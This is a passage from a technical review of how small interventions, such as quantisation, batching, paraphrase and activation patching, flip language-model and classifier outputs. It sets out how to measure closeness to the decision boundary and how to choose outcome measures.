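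Total variation does not solve the margin problem, however. When only two answers compete, a small margin shift changes the leader's probability *p* by about p(1 − p) times the shift. Averaged over evenly spread margins, the change is ρ(0) × (mean absolute margin shift) / 2, which is the same as the formula for flips. Total variation predicts flips well because both depend on the density of margins in the same way, so a test set with twice as many nearly undecided inputs will roughly double both.

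The link between flips and total variation also has limits. Felicio registered predictions for three further models before collecting any data. On computer code, the ratio for one of them, Mistral-Nemo, fell to 0.91, below the registered range, and a second model narrowly missed the range. Under extreme compression, at 2 bits per weight, 94 to 100% of tokens flipped, and formulas for small shifts don't apply. A flip rate also doesn't measure harm. Two pruning methods changed nearly the same share of Gemma-3-4B's tokens, but one lowered accuracy on maths problems by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8.

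### Exact ties from low-precision arithmetic

Most language models run in 16-bit number formats, which can represent only certain values. In bfloat16, a common choice, logits between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so recorded margins come in steps, and two answers whose logits differ slightly in exact arithmetic can end up tied. Felicio found such ties at 0.15% to 6.21% of positions, depending on the model and text, with a median of 1.16%. The software breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary, and a change in the last digit of either logit can reverse the choice.

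Ties also make the estimate of ρ(0) unreliable. No recorded margin lies between zero and the first step, so extrapolating the density down to zero fails. It gave a negative number for 50 of Felicio's 54 combinations of model and text. For Gemma-3-4B, the estimate was −0.012 instead of 0.097. Felicio solved this by computing the model's final layer in 32-bit arithmetic, which is advisable for anyone using the formula.

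Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, show how much ties can contribute to changes in output. They ran a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with speculative decoding, which saves time by guessing several tokens ahead and having the model check them in one pass. In exact arithmetic, this would give the same output as ordinary decoding. In bfloat16, 60% of 150 outputs changed within 128 tokens, whereas none of 60 changed when ordinary decoding was repeated. When they pooled these results with those from two other supposedly equivalent procedures, exact ties made up 1.5% of all positions but 39.2% of the places where outputs first diverged, and no output diverged at a margin above 0.375. *FACT* (2026), also on speculative decoding, reports an even higher share. In bfloat16, 128 of 12,800 positions gave a different token, and about 92% of those were exact ties. In 32-bit arithmetic, none of 52,224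 positions differed.

Khan and Kumar R's prompts also show the effect of near-tie density. On maths problems, 5.6% of positions had margins of 0.25 or less, and 41% of outputs diverged. On two sets of science questions, 10.2% and 10.8% of positions did, and 81% and 74% of outputs diverged. The divergence percentages understate the difference in risk per token, because each output can have only one first divergence. If the risk is the same at every token, they imply that it was 2.5 to 3.2 times as high on the science questions. That is more than near-tie density would predict, but the groups had only 34 to 73 prompts each.

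### Flips from batching alone

Even an experiment that changes nothing meaningful can flip answers. To save time, servers process several prompts together in a batch. This can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects rounding. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect on Qwen2.5-0.5B, another small model. They ran each text alone, alone again as a control, and then in a batch of 32.

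The control produced no flips. Batching, a change with no meaning, produced 62 flips in 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 were at margins below 0.05, which included 1,405 steps, or 4.3% of the total. An experimenter who tested only those 1,405 steps would have found a flip rate of 4.4%, about 23 times as high.

The formula gives a flip rate of the right order of magnitude. A share of 4.3% within 0.05 nats is a density of about 0.86 per nat. The shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.011 nats, and their mean absolute value can't be much larger, so the predicted flip rate is at most about 0.5%. The prediction is rough because 16-bit margins and shifts come in steps.

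In a separate run, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty repeated the measurement in three number formats, again over 32,640 steps.

| Number format | Typical margin shift (nats) | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 0.000012 | 0 |
| 16-bit float | 0.0105 | 45 |
| bfloat16 | 0.0837 | 320 |

When the number format changed from 16-bit float to bfloat16, the typical shift grew about eightfold and the number of flips about sevenfold, close to the proportional increase the formula predicts. In both formats, about half of the shifts were exactly zero because the error was too small to reach the next representable value.

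They also changed the margins while keeping the rounding noise the same. They fine-tuned the model on maths problems with an added penalty for small margins, and compared it with the same model fine-tuned without the penalty. Flips fell from 197 to 128 (35%). The 5th-percentile margin across steps rose from 0.375 to 0.5, which implies that the density near the boundary fell by about a quarter. Flips therefore fell as predicted, and by close to the predicted amount, but the penalty also lowered accuracy on the maths problems by 2.9 percentage points.

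Flip rates from batching depend on technical details unrelated to the model's preferences. Batching shifted more than half of the margins in bfloat16 when texts were 256 tokens long, but none when they were 512 tokens long. Running the baseline and the intervention in batches of different sizes may therefore add flips that the intervention didn't cause, and a control at one text length doesn't rule this out at another.

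Larger models behave similarly. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found that batching flipped 0.3 to 1.3% of tokens in five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, mostly where the margin was small. In four of the models, the replacement token was always among the top three candidates. In the fifth, which was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, this was true of only 77% of flips, so a formula that considers only the top two candidates would fit it less well.

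Changing one token doesn't always change the final answer, so an experiment that scores whole answers needs a baseline measured on whole answers. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, graded a 4-billion-parameter model's answers to 3,380 benchmark questions. Sending the same questions in a different order changed whether 1.7% of the answers were correct. Seven technical settings that should make no difference in exact arithmetic had about as much effect as reordering, each changing between 1.5% and 1.8%. The tenth of questions with the smallest margins at any point in the answer accounted for 70% of the changes in correctness from these settings.

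Storing the model's intermediate results in 8 bits changed 3.4% of the grades, about twice as many as reordering. This larger disturbance also flipped answers with moderate margins, which the inequality allows. Accuracy changed by only 0.13 percentage points, because nearly as many answers became right as became wrong.

Rane's baseline was uncertain because, among three runs with identical settings, each pair differed on between 25 and 62 questions. When Rane used the pair with 25 differences as the baseline, the test gave a false positive for the third run, even though nothing had been changed. Rane therefore recommends at least three repeated runs, including some with the questions reordered.

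## Measuring how close an input is to the boundary

A predicted flip rate is only as accurate as the margins used to calculate it. Experimenters who can see a model's logits can get the margin by subtracting one logit from another, but many commercial models return only text, and some write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The table compares four ways to measure closeness.

| Measure | What it requires | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
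|---|---|---|---|
| Top-two logit margin | All logits from one run | Tasks where a single token or class decides the answer | Two spellings of one answer can look like rivals |
| Log-odds between named answers | Log-probabilities of those answers | Yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions | Ignores refusals and any other reply |
| Disagreement among repeated samples | Many answers, but no logits | Closed models, and models that reason first | Can't separate inputs that are far from the boundary |
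| Smallest input change that flips the answer | Usually gradients, and an input that can change smoothly | Robustness tests on image classifiers | Attacks give only an upper bound |

### Reading the margin from one run

Computing the top-two logit margin requires one run of the model and no correct labels. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), a study of when image classifiers should abstain, notes that when there are only two possible answers, the highest probability and the entropy (a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability) rank inputs exactly as the margin does.

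With more than two answers, two inputs can have the same highest probability but very different margins. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1% on one input, while on another it gives its leading answer 50% and ten others 5% each. The margins are 0.02 and 2.3 nats. The leading answer's logit is a worse substitute for the margin than the highest probability is, because adding a constant to every logit changes the leading logit but not the output. When Kalita and Singh used this logit to separate an image classifier's right predictions from its wrong ones, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.80, compared with 0.87 for the margin.

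In a language model, the two leading tokens may be versions of the same answer. If "Yes" has a probability of 45%, "yes" 44% and "No" 11%, the top-two margin is only 0.02 nats, even though the affirmative answer leads "No" by 2.1 nats. Adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each answer before comparing answers fixes this. *The Margin Knows the Background* similarly pools the logits of bird species and similar labels into two broader classes before computing any score.

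Log-odds between named answers avoid some of this trouble because the experimenter chooses the answers beforehand. *Seeing without Looking* (2026), which tests whether visual benchmarks require the image, computes log P(yes) − log P(no) at the first token of the answer. It repeats the calculation with an object blacked out, with the object swapped for another, and with no image. Every calculation compares the same two answers, so the experimenter can track the signed margin even when it crosses zero and the model's preference between them changes.

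But log-odds leave out everything else the model might write. If a model gives "yes" 0.8%, "no" 0.2% and most of the rest to the opening of a refusal, the log-odds favor "yes" by 1.4 nats, even though the model will almost never give either answer. Two papers from 2024 documented this problem in the instruction-tuned models of the time, which were trained to follow requests. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first token's probabilities heavily misrepresented the answers the models went on to write, and were more sensitive to the prompt's format than those answers were. *Look at the Text* (2024) shows an example where Llama2-7b-Chat's most probable option letter differed from its written answer. Newer models may behave better, but this is easy to check. An experimenter can record the total probability of the two answers, and compare the sign of the log-odds with the model's written answer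 on a sample of inputs.

Closeness to the boundary is even harder to measure for free-form answers. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) defines a decision boundary for whole generated texts, where two complete sequences tie, and shows why nobody can compute it directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ten-token answers, there are about 5 × 10⁹³ pairs of sequences to compare. In practice, experimenters restrict the model to a short list of answers, or sample complete replies and sort them by meaning.

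### Estimating closeness from repeated answers

When a model returns only text, an experimenter can ask the same question many times. If *p* is the share of replies that give one of two answers, a common measure of disagreement is

u = 1 − |2p − 1|.

This measure is 1 when the replies split evenly and 0 when they all agree. Huang and Zhang used it to estimate how close moral questions were to the decision boundaries of eleven closed models, with 21 replies per question.

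If the model samples a single yes-or-no token at temperature 1 (the setting that leaves its probabilities unchanged), *u* can be calculated from the margin, because 2p − 1 equals tanh(m/2). The table shows the value that *u* would approach with unlimited samples and the chance that 21 samples all agree.

| Margin (nats) | u with unlimited samples | Chance that 21 samples all agree |
|---|---|---|
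| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.09 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 87% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 99.9% |

Sampling therefore measures closeness well near the boundary and poorly far from it. Inputs with margins of 5 and 10 nats will usually both score *u* = 0, although a push of 6 nats would flip only the first. Getting the same reply every time doesn't guarantee a large margin either. Huang and Zhang calculate that 21 matching replies are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a 13% probability of the other answer, or a margin of only 1.9 nats. Some of the questions on which sonnet-5's replies all agreed may therefore have been fairly close to the boundary, which could help explain why a user's opinion moved the model by 17.5 percentage points on them. Lowering the 13% to 1%, a margin of 4.6 nats, would take about 300 matching replies per question.

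Chance also distorts *u* at the boundary. When the model is equally likely to give either answer, a question scores about 0.82 on average with 21 replies, not 1, because random samples rarely split as evenly as possible. Narrow bins would sort questions mostly by chance. Huang and Zhang use a wide bin for questions near the boundary. It covers *u* of at least 0.35, which means that four or more of the 21 replies gave the less common answer.

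The measure doesn't show which side of the boundary an input is on, so *p* should be recorded alongside it. It also depends on the sampling temperature. A question with a 2-nat margin at temperature 2 has the same *u* as a question with a 1-nat margin at temperature 1. Huang and Zhang used each provider's default temperature, so equal values of *u* need not mean equal margins in different models. Measuring the effect requires fresh samples, because using the same replies to estimate both *u* and the effect introduces errors.

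### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps and then gives its answer. By that point the reasoning has often settled the matter, and the margin at the answer token mostly reflects how clearly the preceding text implies the answer. The probability of answer *a* to prompt *x*, before any reasoning exists, is an average over all the chains of reasoning *r* that the model might write:

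P(a | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(a | x, r).

Suppose 60% of a model's chains lead to answer A and 40% to B, and each chain gives its own conclusion a probability of 99%. The logits after a single chain show a margin of 4.6 nats. Averaged over all chains, however, A has a probability of 59.8% and leads B by 0.4 nats, a lead that a small change to the prompt could easily reverse. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) likewise argues that the relevant uncertainty is over answers after combining the different reasoning paths.

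Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured how much reasoning inflates answer probabilities in models that take images and text. They scored each measure of confidence by how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. On MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, the probability of the written answer scored 0.43 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model that answers directly. For the version trained to reason, it scored 0.01, although accuracy rose from 64% to 80%. The score for agreement among ten sampled answers rose from 0.35 to 0.77.

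To find the cause, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 chains of reasoning that mentioned the final answer, masked every mention, and had the model score the same answer again. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 it had without reasoning. Masking the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21, so the mentions of the answer caused much of the inflation. But agreement among samples was not always better. On a task of identifying cat and dog breeds, the score for agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.22 in the reasoning model. These tests also concern whether answers were right, not whether an intervention would flip them, so they only suggest that answer-token margins misjudge the distance to the boundary.

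Falling uncertainty during reasoning doesn't solve the problem. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that uncertainty falls similarly in chains that reach right answers and chains that reach wrong ones, although the two kinds differ in some stretches.

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, measure closeness throughout the reasoning. They cut off a chain of reasoning at selected points, have the model complete it several times from each point, and count the final answers. In one example, 12 is the most common answer at first, but 18 later overtakes it. Testing sixteen open models, they found that chains with the same final answer and similar changes in uncertainty could differ substantially in which answers were most common along the way.

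Which of these distributions an experimenter needs depends on where they intervene. If they edit the prompt, they need the distribution of answers before any reasoning, because the model will write new reasoning in response. If they intervene partway through the reasoning, they need the distribution at that point. If they keep the whole chain fixed and patch an activation at the answer token, the ordinary next-token margin is correct, because the reasoning can no longer change. The result then provides little evidence about what the same patch would do if the model could reason again.

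### The smallest change that flips the answer

Adversarial attacks are small changes to an input designed to fool a model. Researchers who study them measure an input's distance to the boundary as the size of the smallest change to the input that makes the model label it differently.

The distance from an input to the boundary has an exact formula for a simple classifier that computes f(x) = w·x + b and chooses between two labels by the sign of *f*. The boundary is flat, so the shortest path meets it at a right angle and has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖. A neural network's boundary is curved, so *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) approaches it in repeated steps. Each step approximates the network by a linear function with the same value and slope at the current point, moves to the nearest point on that function's boundary, and checks whether the network's label has changed. The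 steps tend to end exactly on the network's boundary, so the algorithm lengthens the total change by 2% to cross it.

With more than two labels, DeepFool calculates the distance to each rival label's boundary by dividing the rival's logit gap by the length of the difference between the two logits' gradients. The runner-up, which has the smallest logit gap, may not have the closest boundary. If the runner-up is 2 nats behind and the gradient difference has length 4, its boundary is 0.5 units away. If a third label is 3 nats behind and the gradient difference has length 10, its boundary is only 0.3 units away.

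An attack gives only an upper bound on the distance. If it changes the label with a perturbation of length 0.3, the boundary is at most 0.3 away, but there may be a shorter perturbation that the attack didn't find. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method, DeepFool, is greedy and may miss the shortest one. A weak attack can greatly overestimate the distance. For the image classifier GoogLeNet, DeepFool needed perturbations averaging 0.19% of the image's length, whereas an older one-step method needed 4.7%, about 25 times as much. The comparison favours DeepFool somewhat, because the older method used a single strength for all images, high enough to fool the network on 90% of them. Even so, an experimenter relying on the older method alone would have thought the network far more robust than it was. Exact methods become impractical in networks with more than about 100,000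 activations.

Input distance is even harder to apply to text, since words can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. A tiny shift in the numbers that represent a word may not correspond to any other word. Experimenters can instead measure distance inside the network. The last layer computes logits by a linear formula, so the distance from its input to the boundary between two answers is exactly their logit difference divided by ‖w_a − w_b‖, where w_a and w_b are the weights for those answers. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) measures how far that input can move before the whole set of next-token probabilities changes too much. At earlier layers the boundary is curved again, and *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) found that very close to a tie, rounding errors can break it into scattered fragments.

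### Margin consistency

A logit margin takes one run to compute and an attack takes many, so the margin would be a useful substitute if it ranked inputs in the same order. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a model margin-consistent if inputs farther from the boundary always have larger logit margins. They proved that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every attack size, some cutoff on the logit margin separates the inputs vulnerable to an attack of that size from the rest. If the two measures ordered a pair of inputs differently, an attack size between the inputs' distances from the boundary would flip only the one with the larger margin, and no cutoff could sort them correctly.

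They then tested 32 image classifiers. They used an attack to estimate each input's distance to the boundary, and Kendall's τ to compare the ranking by distance with the ranking by logit margin. τ is 1 if every pair of inputs is in the same order in both rankings and 0 if half of the pairs are. In 30 of the models, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85, so the rankings agreed on 84 to 93% of pairs. The logit margin identified the images whose classification an attack could change by altering each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98.

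The two exceptions had τ values of 0.28 and 0.43, and AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.83. One of them was among the most robust models in the test, so poor robustness does not explain the exceptions. Both were trained with methods that directly increase input distances, but two models are too few to establish a cause. Ngnawé and colleagues partly corrected the ranking by training a small network to predict input distance from each classifier's internal features, which raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62.

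These results are hard to extend to language models. The classifiers had all been trained to resist attacks, and in an ordinary network almost every image may be so close to the boundary that the ranking means little. The distances were also upper bounds from a single attack. They measured the worst possible change of a given size, but an experimenter who paraphrases a prompt isn't looking for the worst paraphrase.

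Later work on less adversarial changes suggests that the logit margin is often the better guide. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* tried to improve on it by estimating the distance to the boundary halfway through a Qwen model. For each rewritten prompt, it took the change in the model's internal state at that depth and used gradients to calculate whether the change would close the margin, much like a single DeepFool step. The estimate predicted which rewrites would break a correct answer with an AUROC of 0.683, well below the 0.869 for the margin alone. Almost none of the rewrites crossed the estimated boundary, including those that did change the answer. Measuring how the network amplified the change was more useful than this local estimate. Combining the margin with the size of the internal change and its growth in the later layers raised the AUROC to 0.907.

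The size of a change to the input can be just as misleading, because distances in pixels are comparable only for changes of the same kind. Kalita and Singh brightened small images by 10%, which altered the pixels about twice as much as JPEG compression did. Brightening flipped 2.8% of predictions, while compression flipped 21.7%.

### When the output margin can be trusted

A prediction that stays the same under several small edits to the input seems more trustworthy than one that changes. Kalita and Singh tested whether such edits provide information about correctness that the model's original output doesn't. They applied the same six mild edits as in their guarantee, such as a slight blur or a two-degree rotation, and calculated a consistency score from how many edits left the label unchanged and how little the model's confidence (the probability of the leading label) moved.

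In 201 evaluations, the consistency score was worse on average than confidence at separating right from wrong predictions, for every family of models. For the largest group of convolutional networks, consistency had an AUROC of 0.819 and confidence had 0.876, and consistency took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. To see why consistency did worse, Kalita and Singh sorted images into ten groups by margin and checked whether the size of the logit change distinguished right from wrong predictions within each group. It hardly did, with an AUROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. The images that flipped mostly had small margins, and the margin can already be calculated from the original output.

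Whether a prediction flips still depends on the size of the logit change, as the flip inequality shows. But on ordinary images, the logit change was about the same for correct and incorrect predictions with equal margins.

Adversarial attacks reversed the result. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 image classifiers by changing each pixel by up to 2/255 of its range, then tried to tell attacked images from clean ones. Consistency separated the two with an AUROC of 0.83. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than chance, because the attack made the classifiers more confident. At 8/255, the figures were 0.73 and 0.02. An attacked image can have a large logit margin and still be very close to the boundary in input distance, because the original image, which has a different label, is only a barely visible change away.

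Random noise also misled the classifiers, whose average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points on noisy images. Consistency beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC on these images, but this advantage was hard to use. When Kalita and Singh trained a detector on clean images to combine the two measures, consistency improved its results on noisy images by only 0.009. Attackers can also fool consistency by optimising images to remain stable under the six edits. This lowered its AUROC to 0.09, although only 6% of these attacks still changed the label, compared with 98% of ordinary ones.

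A model can also be wrong on an input with a large, stable margin, because the margin measures distance from the model's own boundary, which may be in the wrong place. In the retinal scans, one disease made up 8% of the training images but a quarter of the test images. One network recognised only 12% of the cases of this disease, and its wrong answers survived the edits as often as its other answers did. Adjusting the logits for the difference in class frequencies raised the average share of cases recognised, across all the retinal models, from 14% to 53%.

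For interventions on language models, these results support using the output margin when the inputs are ordinary and nobody has designed the disturbance around the model's outputs. If someone has optimised a prompt or steering vector to produce a particular answer, a large margin is weaker evidence of stability, and it is worth testing other small changes directly. These tests should count near-flips as well as flips. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (2026), for example, classes a confident prediction as brittle if, under stress, it either changes or loses at least half of its normalised margin.

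### Comparing margins between models

Margins, like margin shifts, depend on the scale of a model's logits. The standard way to adjust that scale is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant *T*. Researchers choose *T* on examples with known answers to improve calibration, which is how well the probabilities a model gives its answers match how often those answers are right. Setting *T* = 2 halves every margin. An answer that led by 4 nats now leads by 2, and its share of the top two answers' combined probability falls from 98% to 88%. The order of the logits stays the same, so a model that always picks its top token gives the same answers as before, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses. An intervention's margin shifts are also halved, so it flips the same answers as before.

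*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) shows this with language models that judged whether one thing directly causes another. Raising the temperature improved the calibration of Gemma-31B, whose logits had been too far apart, and made less difference to Qwen2.5-72B. It didn't change any of either model's answers. Platt scaling, a related method, also adds a constant to the margin, which moves the boundary and can change answers. This makes it unsuitable for experiments on the model's own decisions.

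Recent language models differ greatly in calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before and after instruction tuning. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and accuracy. The table shows results for three of the models, with the tuned versions tested both on plain text and in the chat format that users normally see.

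| Model | Before tuning | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

All six became more accurate but worse calibrated after tuning, so a 3-nat margin implies a different chance of being right before and after tuning. When judging whether an answer was correct, the models also gave "true" a probability about 16 points higher on average if the answer appeared as their own than if the user had supplied it. Margins should therefore be measured in the same format as the experiment.

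#### Why a 1-nat bin can mislead

If model B's logits are twice model A's, an intervention that pushes every input 0.5 nats towards the boundary in A pushes it 1 nat in B.

| Input | Margin in A | Margin in B | Result in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | flips |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | stays the same |
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.2 | stays the same |
| 4 | 3.2 | 6.4 | stays the same |

The models behave identically, and each flips one answer in four. But among inputs with margins below 1 nat, the flip rate is 50% in A, which has two such inputs, and 100% in B, which has one. This difference arises only because the models are compared at equal margins.

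Calibrating both models would fix this example, since B's best temperature would be twice A's. But calibration matches a model's margins to its accuracy, not to its sensitivity to an intervention, so two perfectly calibrated models can still respond differently to a paraphrase. Calibration also requires questions with known answers, which rules out most moral and political ones. And a temperature chosen on one kind of input may not suit another. Kalita and Singh found overconfidence on noisy images, which shows how large this mismatch can be.

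*The Margin Knows the Background* includes a rank-normalised margin, which replaces each margin with its position in the distribution and can be computed without knowing the correct answers. In the example, inputs 1 and 2 form the lower half for both models, and the flip rates match. However, every model has a lower half, even if none of its inputs are close to the boundary. If the lowest quarter of margins runs from 0 to 1 nat in one model and from 5 to 6 nats in another, the two groups have the same ranks, but a 1-nat push flips every answer in the first group and none in the second.

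#### Margins in units of typical shift

The most direct solution is to divide each margin by how much an ordinary disturbance typically shifts margins in the same model. An experimenter could paraphrase a set of prompts, calculate the typical absolute margin shift, and use it as the unit. If paraphrasing typically shifts margins by 0.2 nats in model A and 0.4 in model B, then input 1, with margins of 0.4 nats in A and 0.8 in B, is two units from the boundary in both. This method doesn't require correct answers, and the logit scale cancels out.

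*ADS-C* (2026) applies the same idea to a method that distorts a classifier's outputs so that others can't train a copy on them. For each rival answer, it divides the gap by the rate at which the distortion closes it. The smallest result is the strength at which the original answer flips. The median rate for the fastest-gaining rival was about 17 nats per unit of strength, 25 times the 10th-percentile margin. An input with that margin and the median rate would flip at a strength of about 0.04.

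Using one unit for a whole model assumes that shifts don't depend on margins. This was nearly true in *ADS-C*, where the rank correlation between the rate and the margin was 0.12 on one dataset and 0.18 on another. It was also nearly true in Kalita and Singh's convolutional networks, where the corresponding correlation was −0.02. It was not true of the unrelated passages that Wang and colleagues inserted. In such cases, the unit should come from inputs near the boundary.

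The disturbance that sets the unit also has to differ from the intervention under study. Suppose a user's objection shifts one model's margin by 1 nat and another's by 2, with logits on the same scale. If the experimenter measures each model's margins in units of its own response to the objection, the shift is one unit in both models, which hides the fact that the second shift was twice as large.

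Margins in raw nats are sometimes a good enough measure of closeness. Felicio found that the share of tokens with margins below 1 nat had a correlation of 0.991 with how easily compression flipped a model's tokens, across 45 combinations of model and text. This relationship held for model-generated text, but natural text flipped much less than it would predict, so a 1-nat cutoff that works on one kind of text needs checking on another.

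## Choosing an outcome measure for patching and ablation

An experimenter who knows the margins still has to choose how to score a patch or an ablation, because the same intervention can look decisive on one measure and useless on another. The result also depends on the direction of the patch, which sets the starting margin.

### Restoring and breaking a behaviour

In the earlier patching example, "The Colosseum is in" can serve as the clean prompt, which produces the behaviour under study, and "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted prompt, where a changed detail leads to a different answer. In what Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, the experimenter copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether "Rome" comes back. In what they call noising, the experimenter copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether "Rome" disappears. Restoring the answer shows that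 the activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and breaking it shows that the activation is necessary to keep it.

Breaking a component and restoring it can give different results. If a circuit needs both components A and B, like an AND gate, breaking either one stops the behaviour, but restoring only one when both are broken does nothing. If either component is enough, like an OR gate, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but breaking only one has no effect. An experimenter who patches in only one direction can therefore miss both A and B.

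When the outcome is a flip, however, a circuit that only adds up contributions can look like either gate. Suppose A and B each add 2 nats to the signed margin ("Rome" minus "Paris") on the clean prompt and nothing on the corrupted one. The table shows the results for two contributions from the rest of the model.

| | Rest of the model adds −1 nat | Rest of the model adds −3 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 3 | 1 |
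| Corrupted run | −1 | −3 |
| Restoring A or B | −1 to 1, flips | −3 to −1, stays the same |
| Breaking A or B | 3 to 1, stays the same | 1 to −1, flips |
| Gate that the flips suggest | OR | AND |

Every patch in the table shifts the margin by 2 nats, and only the starting margins differ. Flips alone are therefore poor evidence about how components combine.

### What each measure records

Patching studies usually report accuracy, the probability of the right answer, its log-probability, or the logit difference between two named answers, which is the same as the signed margin. The next table shows how much each measure changes when an intervention shifts the logit difference by 2 nats towards the right answer and there are only two answers.

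| | Starts far on the wrong side | Starts just on the wrong side | Starts far on the right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −6 to −4 | −1 to 1 | 4 to 6 |
| Accuracy | stays wrong | becomes right | stays right |
| Change in probability | +1.6 points | +46 points | +1.6 points |
| Change in log-probability | +1.98 nats | +1.00 nats | +0.02 nats |

Accuracy changes only when an intervention moves the model's output across the decision boundary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it can hide a component that contributes to the answer but isn't decisive. It can also make one of many contributing components look solely responsible because intervening on that one happened to move the output across the boundary. They still consider accuracy suitable for confirming a finished circuit, when the question is whether the model gets the answer right.

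Probability changes only slightly under the other two pushes. Log-probability changes a lot when the right answer is unlikely, but little when it is already likely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, give the example of a probability that rises from 99% to 99.9999%. The token's logit has to rise by 9.22 nats, but its log-probability rises by only 0.01. A fall from 1% to 0.0001% takes a logit change of the same size, and it changes the log-probability by 9.21 nats. An experimenter who averages log-probabilities would therefore conclude that an intervention hardly affects confident right answers, even if it shifts their logits as much as those of other answers.

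*Forbidden Facts* instead uses the log-odds of the right answer against all other tokens combined, ln(p / (1 − p)). If one token's logit rises by *c* and the others stay the same, its log-odds rise by exactly *c*, whatever their starting value. The logit difference has the same property, but it compares the right answer with only one alternative. A component that raises the logits of all city names equally increases the log-odds of "Rome", because city names become more likely relative to other words, but leaves the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" unchanged. The logit difference is therefore better for finding components that favor one city over another, while the log-odds also detect components that make the model name a city at all.

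Heimersheim and Nanda compared the measures by patching GPT-2 medium one layer at a time on a prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference produced a jump in probability, after which both probability and log-probability levelled off. The rank of the right answer changed abruptly around layer 15 and very little elsewhere. Someone who looked at only one of these measures could easily place the important computation in the wrong layers. Since the measures take very little computation once the model has run, Heimersheim and Nanda advise using several and trusting the logit difference most when the results conflict.

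### Early comparisons on GPT-2

The preference for logit differences comes partly from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023). Zhang and Nanda re-examined the hypothesis that language models recall a fact mainly while processing the last token of its subject, such as the end of "The Eiffel Tower". In GPT-2 XL, they divided the summed effects of patches at that token by the effects at the subject's middle tokens.

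| How the experimenters corrupted the subject | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced it with a similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to it | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The probability results supported the hypothesis more strongly under both kinds of corruption. With noise, the two measures also ranked the positions differently. Zhang and Nanda did not sort the prompts by margin, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference between the measures came from inputs near the boundary.

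Zhang and Nanda also found a floor effect when measuring probability. GPT-2 small can complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", and earlier research had identified two attention heads that work against the right name. Restoring one of these heads should lower the right name's probability. But in the corrupted runs that probability averaged only 3%, so it could not fall by more than 3 points. Detecting a head required a fall of 2.7 points, and one of the heads went undetected because it produced a fall of only 2.2. With a stronger corruption, which left the right name with a probability of 0.05%, they detected neither head using probability but still detected both using the logit difference.

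Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, reported a similar contrast between logit differences and flips on the same task. GPT-2 small preferred the right name by 3.5 nats on average. They measured the fraction of this preference that a patch removed and the interchange accuracy, which is how often the model switched to the other name. A patch along one direction in a middle layer removed 46.7% of the preference but switched only 4.2% of the answers.

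Makelov and colleagues considered the first figure more informative. Circuits often have several components that carry the same signal, and three components that each remove about half the preference would together reliably change the answer, even if none could do so alone. They also argued that the model doesn't normally use this direction, which is a problem with learned interventions that a better outcome measure can't solve.

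### Accuracy at its floor and ceiling

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited a standard experiment in which researchers zero one attention head at a time and measure how much worse the model performs. It tested GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, on two tasks. In the copying task, the model saw four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. In the arithmetic task, it had to add two numbers between 1 and 20. The model got 99.5% of the copying examples and 0.0% of the sums right.

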